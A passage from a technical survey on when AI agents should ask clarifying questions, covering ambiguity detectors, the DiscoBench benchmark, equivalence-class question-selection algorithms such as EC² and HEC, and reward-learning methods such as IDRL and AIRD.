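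Lee and colleagues instead call a question ambiguous if its valid answers logically conflict, meaning that at least two can't both be correct under a single interpretation. Their detector, ARCHIVE, first uses a small classifier to catch visibly broken queries such as "what is the". For the rest, a language model generates up to ten different answers as short statements. A second model compares every pair of statements and estimates the probabilities that one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. These estimates form a grid, which a trained classifier uses together with the question to judge whether the question is ambiguous. During training, Lee and colleagues added a false answer to the set and penalised the classifier if its output changed. A single false answer contradicts all the others, which fills one row and column of the grid with contradictions, while real ambiguity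 spreads them more widely.

They tested it on QuireQA, a set of 4,703 queries that they labelled by their own criterion. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most members of a class and seldom includes wrong ones. On short factual questions without supporting passages, using Qwen2.5-14B, ARCHIVE scored 61 for ambiguous questions and 86 for unambiguous ones. Answer entropy scored 50 for ambiguous questions but only 2 for unambiguous ones, because it recognised almost no question as clear.

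ARCHIVE had an advantage on QuireQA because it trained on that dataset, whose labels follow the definition it was built to detect. It also did better on trivia questions it hadn't trained on, with scores of 79 and 69, though its lead over the best alternatives was smaller. The definition of ambiguity also matters for other results. AmbigQA's annotators marked "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the answers include a peak, a state and a country. The question is clear by the conflict criterion, since all three describe the same place. Some of the "ambiguous" questions that Su and Cardie used may therefore not have needed clarification.

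Two answers can conflict without requiring different actions. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, an assistant can reply that it is Tbilisi if she means the country and Atlanta if she means the state, and most people would prefer that to a question. Likewise, two programs can contain quite different code and give the same output on every input. Compatible answers can also lead to incompatible actions. A person who wants advice about a desk can read ten suggestions, but an agent that can afford only one set of shelves has to choose. Lee and colleagues left out queries whose answers depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", because they wanted stable labels. This excludes many of the facts that an agent would have to ask about.

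*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from the clarified versions of a question that a model generates, without answering them. It generally matches or beats methods that also answer each version, and it uses less computation. Its score had a consistent but modest lead when used to decide when to ask on AmbigQA. The drawback for an agent is that, without the answers, the method cannot directly detect when two interpretations lead to the same answer.

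### Simulating the user's reply

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) measure how much a user's possible replies to a clarifying question vary. Their detector, INTENT-SIM, has a language model write a clarifying question about the request and then answer it ten times in the user's place. Another model groups the replies that mean the same, and the score is the entropy of the groups. In one of their examples, the question is what kind of trunk is meant in the sentence "There, on the trunk." The simulated replies are 60 percent the back of a car and 40 percent a storage chest, which gives a score of 0.97 bits.

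This score measures how unsure the model is about the reply to a particular question. If the task is to translate the sentence, the reply matters only if the target language has different words for the two kinds of trunk, but the score would be the same if it had one word for both. Like other measures of uncertainty, the score also leaves out the harm of a wrong guess.

Zhang and Choi's method for comparing detectors comes closer to measuring the value of information than INTENT-SIM does. They allow questions about a fixed share of the inputs, such as 30 percent, choose the inputs that each detector scores highest, and measure how well the language model then does the whole task. A question doesn't improve the result if the model would have given the right output anyway, or if it still gives a wrong output after the reply. To keep poor wording from affecting the comparison, they had GPT-3.5,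 which could see all the interpretations, write the questions and replies.

Zhang and Choi first measured how much clarification could help. With clarification on every input, GPT-3's accuracy in question answering rose from 51.8 to 61.8 percent when they sampled intended readings roughly as often as people mean them. When they gave every reading equal weight, it rose from 22.7 to 40.8 percent. Clarification helped less in the realistic case because many ambiguous questions have one reading that most people intend, just as "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. In translation, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's score fell from 50.0 to 43.2 percent with clarification, which Zhang and Choi attribute to its weakness in the other language.

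The detectors were weak. Choosing 30 percent of inputs at random would capture 30 percent of the possible gain on average. With GPT-3 on question answering, INTENT-SIM captured 49 percent, the same as the entropy of sampled answers. On translation it captured 24 percent, worse than choosing at random. Zhang and Choi also calculated how often each detector would rank an input that clarification improves above one that it doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. INTENT-SIM had the best score in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 are old, and current models may imitate users better.

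This method of comparison counts all mistakes within a task equally, and all questions equally, so it can't give a detector a higher score for asking only about requests where a mistake would be serious. Because the question budget is fixed in advance, the test shows which inputs a detector would ask about first, but not whether it would stop asking at the right point.

### Answers that the model knows

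Whether a question is worth asking also depends on which answers the agent could give after the reply. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question is ambiguous regardless of what a model knows, but a model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one correct answer. They call the full set of correct answers *world ambiguity* and the part that a given model can produce *model ambiguity*. In their scheme, a model should decline to answer if it knows none of the correct answers, answer if it knows one, and ask for clarification if it knows several.

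Their method, CircleClar, tests what a model knows by having it list plausible answers. For each one, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer would be correct, then answers the rewritten question several times. CircleClar keeps the answers that the model reliably gives again. It counts two clarifications as the same if they lead to the same answer, so it ignores differences in interpretation that don't affect the answer. This makes it closer to a test of decision relevance than INTENT-SIM, which counts any difference in the replies. Most of the existing detectors in the comparison, which included INTENT-SIM, did little better than chance at predicting whether a model knew more than one correct answer. CircleClar did best overall, both at this and at choosing among the three responses.

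The rule for choosing a response leaves out two things that affect the value of a question. First, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores how likely each interpretation is, so a reading that almost nobody intends counts as much as the obvious one. Second, it ignores what a model that knows only one answer could do instead of giving it. The model could ask which film the user means and, if the user says "the new one", look up the answer or admit that it doesn't know. If either is better for the user than a confident wrong name, the question can be worth asking.

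### When a benchmark plants the ambiguity

Researchers often create test cases with known ambiguities by removing details. A scoring rule can then wrongly treat every removed detail as something the agent should have asked about. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) presents DiscoBench, a benchmark for agents that search the web. One of its measures has this problem, but not all of them do.

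DiscoBench contains 211 multi-step questions with a total of 463 planted gaps. One question was originally about a game from the studio Pathea that won the bronze prize at a particular awards ceremony. In the rewritten version, the game is described only as having "won an award", which fits two of the studio's games. If the agent asks about the award, a simulated user supplies the missing name. If the agent picks the wrong game, it may carry on through the later steps without any sign of the mistake.

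The detection score counts a success when the agent asks about the planted gap and a miss when it doesn't, even if its answer is correct. Agents given one version of the instructions are warned that a correct guess "still counts as missing the ambiguity". Not rewarding luck makes sense because the value of a question depends on what the agent knew beforehand, so an agent that guessed at random should still have asked, even if it guessed correctly. But an agent that answers without asking gets the same score whether it guessed at random or found good evidence for one game.

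Some questions may also have needed no clarification. During quality control, Tao and colleagues gave each question to an agent that could search but not ask for clarification. If the agent found the right answer, they recorded this but removed the question only if it also failed another check, for example because it could be answered from memory.

The other measures show whether the questions helped. Tao and colleagues report how often agents get the final answer right and how many steps they pass, and both measures count a correct guess as a success. They also report whether a question led to progress, and how many questions, tool calls and tokens each agent used. On the 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached, the models passed an average of 93 percent when they searched and then asked, 57 percent when they guessed after at most three searches, and 52 percent when they guessed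 after more. The models chose when to ask, so the steps in the three groups may differ in difficulty, but every model showed a large gap. Five models were 27 to 40 points more accurate when they received questions without the planted gaps, so most of those gaps evidently mattered.

Better detection didn't reliably produce better results. When the instructions warned agents about ambiguity, the average detection score over ten models rose from 45 to 65, but final accuracy rose only from 29 to 34 percent. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7 asked 1.05 questions per task, up from 0.58, and its detection score rose by 20 points, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8 to 38.9 percent. DiscoBench counts the extra questions but doesn't penalize them, so its scores don't show whether a gain in accuracy was worth the interruptions.

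### Where detection is enough

In tests like DiscoBench and AmbigQA, an agent that detects ambiguity needs little further judgment to tell whether it is decision-relevant. Suppose each reading has a different answer, the exact answer scores 1 and any other scores 0, and the agent is sure to answer correctly once it knows the reading. If the likeliest reading has probability p, the best guess scores p on average, and learning the reading for certain raises the expected score by 1 − p. Any doubt about the reading then gives a question some value, because each reading calls for a different answer.

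Ranking by entropy can still put such questions in the wrong order. Two equally likely readings have an entropy of 1 bit, and perfect information about them is worth 0.5. If one reading has a probability of 60 percent and nine others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.2 bits, but perfect information is worth only 0.4. An agent that can find the probability of the most likely reading should use that instead of entropy. The argument for relying on detection also fails if the agent is allowed to give both answers, as it might when asked for the capital of Georgia.

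Outside such tests, detection can serve as a quick first filter. If a request has only one reading and includes all the facts the agent needs, the agent can act without working out utilities. ARCHIVE took 0.13 seconds per query and made 3.3 calls to a large language model on average, against 10 or 11 for methods that sample answers or replies. It was 16 times faster than its most accurate competitor, a prompt that has the model reason step by step. The average number of calls was low partly because a third of the test queries were visibly broken and needed no call. With fewer of those, it would be closer to five.

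A filter needs different settings from a detector that triggers questions directly. If the filter wrongly flags a clear request, the agent does some extra calculation, finds that a question is worth nothing, and acts. If it wrongly passes an ambiguous request, no later step will catch the mistake, so it should flag too much rather than too little. GPT-4.1's labels in Su and Cardie's experiment would trigger far too many needless questions if used directly, but they would be usable, though imperfect, as a filter. They would spare the agent the calculation for about half of the clear questions and miss a quarter of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4's labels would miss 85 percent of the ambiguous ones. The filter has to look for missing facts as well as unclear words, or the agent will order the boiler filter without considering a question.

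## Grouping readings by the action they call for

One question may not be enough, so an agent needs a rule for choosing each question and a rule for when to stop. To learn exactly what the person meant, it has to keep asking until one reading is left. But it can often stop sooner, once all the remaining readings call for the same action. Several algorithms from research on medical tests, experiments and robots aim directly for that point. The papers that describe them call the readings "hypotheses" and the questions "tests".

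### One group for each reading

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, define the problem of *equivalence class determination*. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, a probability for each, and a set of tests with known costs. Each hypothesis fixes the result of every test, so a result rules out every hypothesis that predicts a different one. Each hypothesis also belongs to exactly one group. The agent must keep testing until all the remaining hypotheses are in a single group, and it tries to do so at the lowest expected cost.

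For a clarifying question, readings belong in the same group if they share a best action. For example, reward functions, which score a robot's behaviour, can form a group if the same plan is best under all of them, and programs can form one if they give the same outputs.

Golovin and colleagues' algorithm for this problem is EC², short for equivalence class edge cutting. It works as follows.

1. Draw an edge between every two readings that are in different groups. Readings in the same group get no edge, because the agent doesn't need to tell them apart.
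2. Give each edge a weight equal to the product of the two readings' probabilities.
3. For each question, work out which edges each possible answer would cut. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the reading at either end. Average the weight cut over the possible answers, and divide by the cost of the question.
4. Ask the question with the highest result, remove the readings that the answer rules out, and repeat until no edges are left.

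Suppose a doctor asks her agent to book a train to "Monday's conference". Eight conferences start that day, four in Paris and four in Berlin, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the one she means. The ticket depends only on the city, so the eight readings form two groups of four. Each Paris reading has an edge to each Berlin reading, which makes 16 edges. Each edge weighs 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, so the total weight is 0.25.

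If the agent asks which city she means, either answer rules out one whole group and so cuts all 16 edges. The agent can then buy the ticket, although it still doesn't know which of four conferences she is going to.

Suppose two of the conferences in each city are about surgery and two are about ethics, and the agent asks about the topic instead. Either answer leaves two readings in Paris and two in Berlin, so the cities are still equally likely. Four edges remain between these readings, so the question has cut 12 edges, with a total weight of 0.1875. The city and topic questions each reduce eight equally likely readings to four, so each gains exactly one bit. An agent that ranks questions by information gain about the reading therefore has no reason to prefer the one about the city.

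The agent can calculate the total weight without listing the edges. This weight is half the probability that two independently drawn readings belong to different groups, which depends only on each group's total probability.

The difference between the two kinds of question can be much larger. Suppose a colleague asks the agent, "Can I restart the server?" He could mean any of 100 servers, and the answer is yes for all of them except the one that processes payments. The agent can ask only whether he means a particular server. *Generalized binary search*, a standard method that picks the question expected to rule out the most probability, rates all 100 questions equally. Golovin and colleagues calculate that in a case with this structure, it may need half as many questions as there are hypotheses, or about 50 here. EC² draws 99 edges, all of them to the payments server. Asking about that server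 cuts all 99, while asking about any other cuts about two on average, so EC² asks about the payments server first and needs no second question.

### Questions that only help together

EC² gives the question about the topic three quarters of the score of the question about the city, even though the topic question on its own is worth nothing to the doctor's agent. If the topic question took 30 percent less time to ask than the city question, it would cut more weight per unit of time (0.27 against 0.25). An agent using EC² would then ask it first and waste the doctor's time.

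EC² gives such questions credit because some of them are needed later. Suppose a woman writes, "Book a table tonight if Sam and I finish at the same time." She and Sam each finish at six or at eight, with even odds, and each knows only their own hours. Two of the four possible cases call for a booking. If the agent learns only one of their finishing times, the odds that it should book are still even. Each question therefore has zero value on its own, but the two answers together determine whether to book. An agent that calculates the value of one question at a time would guess without asking either. In EC², the first question cuts three of the four edges and the second cuts the last one.

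Golovin and colleagues prove that looking only one question ahead can lead an agent to ask far more questions than necessary in cases like this. They construct a family of problems in which some tests reveal nothing about the group until the agent has run another test. With 1,024 hypotheses, ten tests are always enough, but a method that chooses each test by its immediate effect on the probabilities of the groups needs about 256 on average. Such methods include choosing tests by their one-step value of information or by information gain about the group.

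The edge weights avoid the problem because they have *adaptive submodularity*, which means that the weight a question is expected to cut never rises as the agent learns more. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) explains that value of information lacks this property because an agent may need several observations before it has reason to change its action. In the booking example, the value of asking the woman when she finishes rises from zero once Sam has replied.

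### How close EC² comes to the best plan

Finding the sequence of questions with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is guaranteed to come close. Golovin and colleagues showed that the expected cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For eight equally likely readings, that limit is about 5.2 times, but EC² finds the best plan in the conference example.

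The proof used a general theorem about greedy methods, which choose whatever looks best at each step, and that theorem was wrong. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, report that other researchers found the flaw in 2017. They also give an example in which the greedy method exceeds the theorem's limit by a factor of at least 1.3. Their example isn't an EC² problem, so the original limit for EC² might still hold, but it is no longer proven. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a replacement theorem with a factor four times as large, which raises the limit for the eight readings from about 5 to about 21.

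These limits get worse when some reading is very unlikely. If a reading has a probability of one in a million, even the original factor is about 29. When all tests cost the same, Golovin and colleagues reduce this effect by adjusting the probabilities before running EC². *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (2025) proves that when each of m readings needs its own action, a similar greedy rule costs at most 8(1 + ln m) times as much as the best plan, whatever the probabilities.

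### Readings that suit several actions

EC² puts each reading in one group, but several actions may be good enough for the same reading. Suppose a woman asks for a hotel near "the office" in a city where her company has three offices, A, B and C. One hotel is a short walk from A and B, another from B and C, and a third from A and C. Each office has two hotels nearby, so each reading belongs to two groups.

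*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) calls this problem *decision region determination*. A decision region is the set of hypotheses for which a given action would succeed, and regions can overlap. The agent stops asking questions when one region contains every remaining hypothesis. If a single hotel were close to all three offices, the agent could book it without asking anything.

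Edges between pairs of readings no longer work. Each pair of offices has a hotel that suits both, so no pair needs an edge. An agent that relied on pairs would stop asking at once, even though no hotel suits all three offices. Putting each office in only one group causes the opposite mistake. If the agent has assigned A to the hotel near A and C, and B to the hotel near B and C, those two offices are in different groups. The agent will then keep asking after it has ruled out C, although one hotel suits both A and B.

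Javdani and colleagues' algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting (HEC), therefore links larger sets. It first merges readings that are in exactly the same regions, then draws a *hyperedge* around every set of k merged readings that no single region contains. A set may repeat a reading, so a hyperedge can also join just two readings that have no action in common. k needs to be at most one more than the largest number of regions that any reading belongs to. In the hotel example, k is 3, and the only hyperedge joins A, B and C. Its weight is the product of their probabilities, 1/27. Either answer to "Do you mean office A?" cuts this hyperedge, and one hotel then suits every remaining office.

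They prove that the last hyperedge disappears exactly when one region contains all the remaining hypotheses, so HEC stops neither too early nor too late. They also prove that its expected number of tests is at most k ln(1/p) + 1 times the smallest possible. This bound assumes that each hypothesis determines every test result without error, every hypothesis has at least one successful action, and the probabilities are rational. When the regions don't overlap, k is 2 and HEC becomes EC². The proof of the bound uses the same flawed theorem, so the factor that now has a sound proof is again four times as large.

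### Films and a robot hand

Javdani and colleagues tested HEC on a film search, using a public dataset of 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. They sorted the films into overlapping groups by similarity and picked one film as the target. Each question showed two films and asked which was closer to the target. The search ended when every film consistent with the answers belonged to the same group. The table gives the average number of questions.

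| Method | 8 groups, each film in 2 | 12 groups, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| HEC | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| EC², with each film assigned at random to one of its groups | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Generalized binary search | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| One-step value of information | 10.3 | 8.8 |

The EC² and binary search figures use HEC's stopping rule, so the gap between them and HEC comes from the choice of questions. A program answered the questions in place of people. It used the same similarity measure the algorithms used to interpret the answers, so every answer was reliable, whereas real viewers would be less consistent.

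In the second experiment, a simulated robot hand had to push a button on a microwave without knowing exactly where the microwave was. It could first feel for it by moving along a path until it touched something. The experiment included 2,000 possible positions, 50 ways to push and 150 exploratory movements. HEC needed fewer movements than EC² and binary search, but the one-step value of information did about as well as HEC. Javdani and colleagues think this is because two or three movements were usually enough. An assistant that expects to ask only one or two questions is more like the robot hand than the film search, so it may lose little by evaluating questions one at a time.

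HEC also becomes slow when many actions suit the same reading. In *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015) report that HEC took 0.03 seconds to choose a question when each film was in one group and up to two minutes when each was in four. When each was in five, it failed to choose one within an hour. For each action, their faster method, DiRECt, sets up an EC² problem of separating the readings that the action suits from all the others. The agent needs to solve only one of these problems, so it stops after the first. In the film search, DiRECt needed more questions than HEC but fewer than the other methods.

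### Serious and trivial mistakes

EC² uses the severity of a mistake to form groups but not to weight the edges between them. Golovin and colleagues find the action with the lowest expected loss after each possible full set of test results, and they group the results by that action. They then weight edges by probability alone, so an edge between two readings weighs the same whether confusing them would lose 1,000 points or 2, as long as the probabilities are equal. This affects only the order of the questions if the agent keeps asking until no edges are left, but if the person loses patience halfway, the agent may not yet have asked the question that would have prevented a 1,000-point mistake. HEC uses even less information about severity, because it treats each action as either a success or a failure.

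Chen and colleagues account for severity with a tolerance. In DiRECt, an action's region contains every case in which its utility is within that tolerance of the best available. For the woman's request to "delete old backups", deleting only those older than a year scores at most 4 points below the best action, whichever age she meant. If the tolerance is 4, this cautious action suits both readings and the agent takes it without asking, but if the tolerance is 3, the agent has to ask.

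The tolerance limits the worst case and ignores how likely it is. If the chance that she meant a year were one in 100,000, the answer would be worth about a hundredth of a point, but an agent with a tolerance of 3 would still ask. Chen and colleagues chose this approach for problems such as medical diagnosis, where the costs of tests and the benefits of treatment have no common unit. An assistant that can measure the burden of a question and the harm of a mistake on the same scale can often stop asking earlier by comparing the two.

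### What the agent has to know beforehand

All these algorithms need a list of readings with probabilities, the answer each reading predicts for each question, and the actions that suit each reading. If the correct reading isn't on the list, an action may suit every listed reading and still be wrong.

Choudhury, Srinivasa and Scherer (2017), in *Bayesian Active Edge Evaluation on Expensive Graphs*, met this problem when they used DiRECt to find safe paths for robots. Their hypotheses were possible arrangements of obstacles, their tests checked whether one short stretch was clear, and each decision region contained the arrangements in which a given path was safe. A map with 10,000 stretches allows 2 to the power of 10,000 arrangements, far too many to list, and DiRECt could end without a path if the real arrangement was missing from its list. They ran DiRECt on a sample of arrangements and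 switched to a cruder method, which treats each stretch as independent, when too few of the sampled arrangements fit the test results. In one helicopter example, the combination found a path after 20 checks, compared with 590 for a leading planner. An assistant could similarly stop relying on its list of readings if an answer fits few or none of them.

Grouping itself is difficult with large models. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, wanted to choose which examples people should label to train a neural network. EC² would have had to sum over every possible network, so they sampled pairs of networks instead and counted the two as different if their predictions disagreed by more than a threshold. This worked better than first sorting the sampled networks into explicit groups.

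Wrong answers are a more serious problem for an assistant, because people misread questions and change their minds. In EC², one wrong answer permanently rules out the correct reading. If any answer might be wrong, none can rule out a reading completely, and *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that some edges may then remain after every available test.

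Golovin and colleagues introduced groups to deal with wrong test results. If exactly one result will be wrong, they make a copy of each hypothesis for each test that could go wrong. They put all the copies of a hypothesis in one group, since the agent doesn't need to know which test was wrong. This works if any two hypotheses predict different results on at least three tests. However, it makes the list of hypotheses longer and requires more questions than an assistant would normally ask.

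They also simulated people choosing between gambles, with some randomness in their choices, and tried to identify which of four economic theories each person followed. One-step value of information and generalized binary search did worse than picking questions at random. A fast approximation of EC² did best when the details of each theory were known, but when those details were uncertain too, information gain did slightly better.

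## Uncertain goals that lead to the same plan

EC² and its relatives start from a finite list of readings, but an agent unsure how much a person values time, money or safety has infinitely many readings to consider, because each value could be any number. Research on *reward learning* deals with this case. The agent infers a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step the agent might take, from what people do or choose, such as how they demonstrate a task or which of two clips of a robot they prefer. The agent then looks for an *optimal policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation that has the highest expected *return*. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less.

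The data seldom single out one reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) informally explains that people can have several reasons for doing the same thing. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data of a given kind would leave more than one candidate. More questions of that kind then cannot identify the true reward, but the agent may already know enough to act.

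### Which differences matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a formal test for when the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce in the limit, and let g(R) be whatever the agent wants to compute from R, such as the set of optimal policies. The use g *tolerates* the ambiguity in the data f if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

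f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Each of the two functions sorts all possible reward functions into groups whose members give the same output. Skalse and colleagues call this grouping the function's *invariance partition*. The condition holds when reward functions that the data can't distinguish always fall in the same group for the intended use. EC² likewise stops asking questions once all the remaining readings are in one group.

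Suppose a robot has to get from the hall to the kitchen. It can go through the corridor, which takes two steps, or through the garden and the porch, which takes three. It can only move forwards, and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.9. Here are two reward functions it might infer.

| Step | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | 0 | 4.5 |
| Corridor to kitchen | 10 | 5 |
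| Hall to garden | 0 | 0 |
| Garden to porch | 0 | 0 |
| Porch to kitchen | 10 | 10 |

The corridor route returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first function and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the second. The garden route returns 8.1 under both, so the robot should take the corridor either way. It could ask, "Do you like it when I enter the corridor, or only when I reach the kitchen?" The answer would tell the two functions apart, but it would have no value because it wouldn't change the robot's route. Asking people to compare complete routes would never separate the functions, because every route has the same return under both.

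*Potential shaping* turns the first function into the second. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each place s, with 0 for the final one, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor of 0.9. In the table, Φ is 5 for the corridor and 0 everywhere else. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting place, so the total for every route from the hall changes by the same amount.

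Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for many kinds of data. Most of these data are enough if the agent only needs an optimal policy for the environment it learned in. Comparisons in which people never make mistakes are an exception, because they reveal only the order of people's preferences. Suppose a woman prefers flying to the train and the train to the coach. The agent can book the train, or a standby ticket with an even chance of a flight or a coach. The better choice depends on how much she dislikes the coach, which her order of preference doesn't reveal.

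The agent can learn more from the woman's comparisons if she sometimes makes mistakes than if she never does. In the standard model of human choice, people pick the better option more reliably when the difference in return is larger. If she chose the flight over the train 73 percent of the time, the difference would be one unit on the model's scale, and at 88 percent it would be two. But this works only if the model is right and she answers the same question many times, which no assistant could ask her to do.

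The test is also stricter than an agent needs. If g(R) is the whole set of optimal policies, two reward functions fail the test when their sets differ at all, even if both sets contain a policy that the agent could safely follow. The test also doesn't distinguish a large loss from a trivial one. So although questions about the reward have no value for the intended use when the reward functions pass, there may be no question worth asking even when they fail.

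### When the environment changes

Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Other differences between reward functions are harmless in one environment and harmful in the next.

Suppose a delivery robot learns by watching couriers take parcels to an island. They can use the bridge, which is worth 3, or the ferry, which arrives on time for half of its crossings. One possible reward function gives 8 for arriving on time by ferry and 0 for arriving late. Another gives 0 for on time and 8 for late. The ferry is worth 4 on average under both, so a courier with either reward function would take it, and watching them can't reveal which function is right. Then the ferry company improves its service, and 90 percent of crossings are on time. The ferry is now worth 7.2 on average under the first function and 0.8 under the second, so the robot should take the bridge if the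 second is right. Asking whether the ferry should arrive on time or late can now change the robot's route, which it couldn't do before the service improved.

Suppose the outcome probabilities of some actions differ between the old environment and the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any average rewards we choose for those actions, some reward function gives exactly those averages in the new environment while matching the true function's averages in the old one. For instance, a reward of 124 for arriving on time and −116 for arriving late gives the improved ferry an average of 100. Data that reveal only averages over outcomes therefore place no limit on an action's average reward once its outcome probabilities have changed.

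The theorem describes what the data guarantee, but an agent usually has other grounds for judgement. If it already believes that people dislike late parcels, it will give little weight to a function that rewards lateness. It could also ask a courier to compare a punctual delivery with a late one. The result also depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome. If rewards can depend only on the situation and the action, this kind of ambiguity disappears.

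### Asking about the difference between plans

An agent that will act only in the environment it already knows can choose questions by how much the answers could affect its plan. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called IDRL.

1. Keep a probability distribution over reward functions, based on the answers so far.
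2. Draw several reward functions from it and find a nearly optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
3. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. Ask the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference.
5. Update the distribution, refresh the candidates from time to time, and repeat.

When the questions run out, the agent optimises a policy for its average estimate of the reward.

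The third and fourth steps reduce the number of questions. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits them. If two policies visit a state equally often, its reward doesn't affect the difference between their returns. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a robot has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two policies could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards for the apple and the corn. IDRL needs two questions, whereas trying to learn the whole reward function requires asking about all four foods.

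Suppose, for example, that the robot's estimates of the ratings are independent and follow normal distributions, with a variance of 100 for the cherry, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. The difference between the policies is the apple's rating minus the corn's, so its variance is 5. An accurate answer about the apple would reduce this to 1, one about the corn would reduce it to 4, and one about the cherry would leave it at 5. The robot therefore asks about the apple first, although it is much less certain about the cherry.

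IDRL still measures the information a question provides, which isn't quite the same as the question's value. If the robot knew that the apple was worth between 2 and 20 points more than the corn, the size of the difference would be very uncertain, but the plan would be settled. IDRL avoids asking about the size of the difference only because the losing policy drops out when the agent refreshes its list of candidates, so an agent with an outdated list can waste questions.

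Lindner and colleagues tested how much the refreshing matters. Two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of their movement. The table gives the average regret of the final policy after 20 questions.

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
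| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Asking questions to learn about the reward did no better than asking at random. Those questions covered the whole corridor, while IDRL asked first about clips near the start, then about clips farther along as the robot learned to move. IDRL's model of the reward was accurate where the choice of policy depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

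The results elsewhere were less striking. In a simple driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain about the reward. On eight standard movement tasks, with a neural network as the reward model and 1,400 simulated comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few tasks, including one with a running "cheetah". IDRL also needs far more computing because the agent has to keep solving for new policies. With frequent updates, the corridor tasks took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. The extra computing is worthwhile when a person's time is scarce and computing is cheap.

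### Asking about the reward itself

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model built to find a good policy in one environment may generalise poorly to others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from that problem. In its example, Alice sets up an agent to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. At first she penalises only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the agent correctly picks a nonstop flight for $7, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten about red-eyes, because none of the agent's mistakes drew her attention to them. On the next trip, the agent buys a cheap red-eye that she doesn't want.

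In the first set of flights, the $7 one is best whether or not Alice minds red-eyes, so IDRL would have no reason to ask about them. Active Inverse Reward Design (AIRD) does ask, by offering her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One ranks the $6 flight highest, and the other ranks an $8 daytime flight highest. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but by choosing the function that favors the $8 flight, Alice reveals that she minds red-eyes more than the extra cost.

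AIRD chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain about the true reward. It calculates this from the answers as

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | R), over the possible reward functions R,

where H is entropy. The first term favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. The second subtracts the part of that unpredictability that comes from Alice's own hesitation, so the agent avoids questions that she would answer almost at random.

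Mindermann and colleagues tested AIRD on a navigation task and on simulated flight shopping, with 100 flights described by 20 features. Most experiments had a million possible reward functions. The agent asked 20 questions in one training environment and then acted in 100 new ones. They compared AIRD with an earlier method in which the designer picks the best reward function from the full set, which reveals only what is optimal in training. Even randomly chosen questions with a few options gave lower regret in the new environments after as few as five questions, because they made the designer compare suboptimal behaviours. Selecting informative questions instead of random ones lowered regret further. A program supplied Alice's answers, and the experiments did not establish how accurately real designers would judge such choices.

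IDRL suits an agent that learns and acts in the same place, while AIRD suits one that must finish asking questions before it knows which situations it will face. Although AIRD searches more widely, it can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. If no flight there had an overnight leg, it couldn't have discovered that Alice dislikes overnight legs. It may also ask about differences that would never affect a choice in any environment.

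### Choosing which differences count

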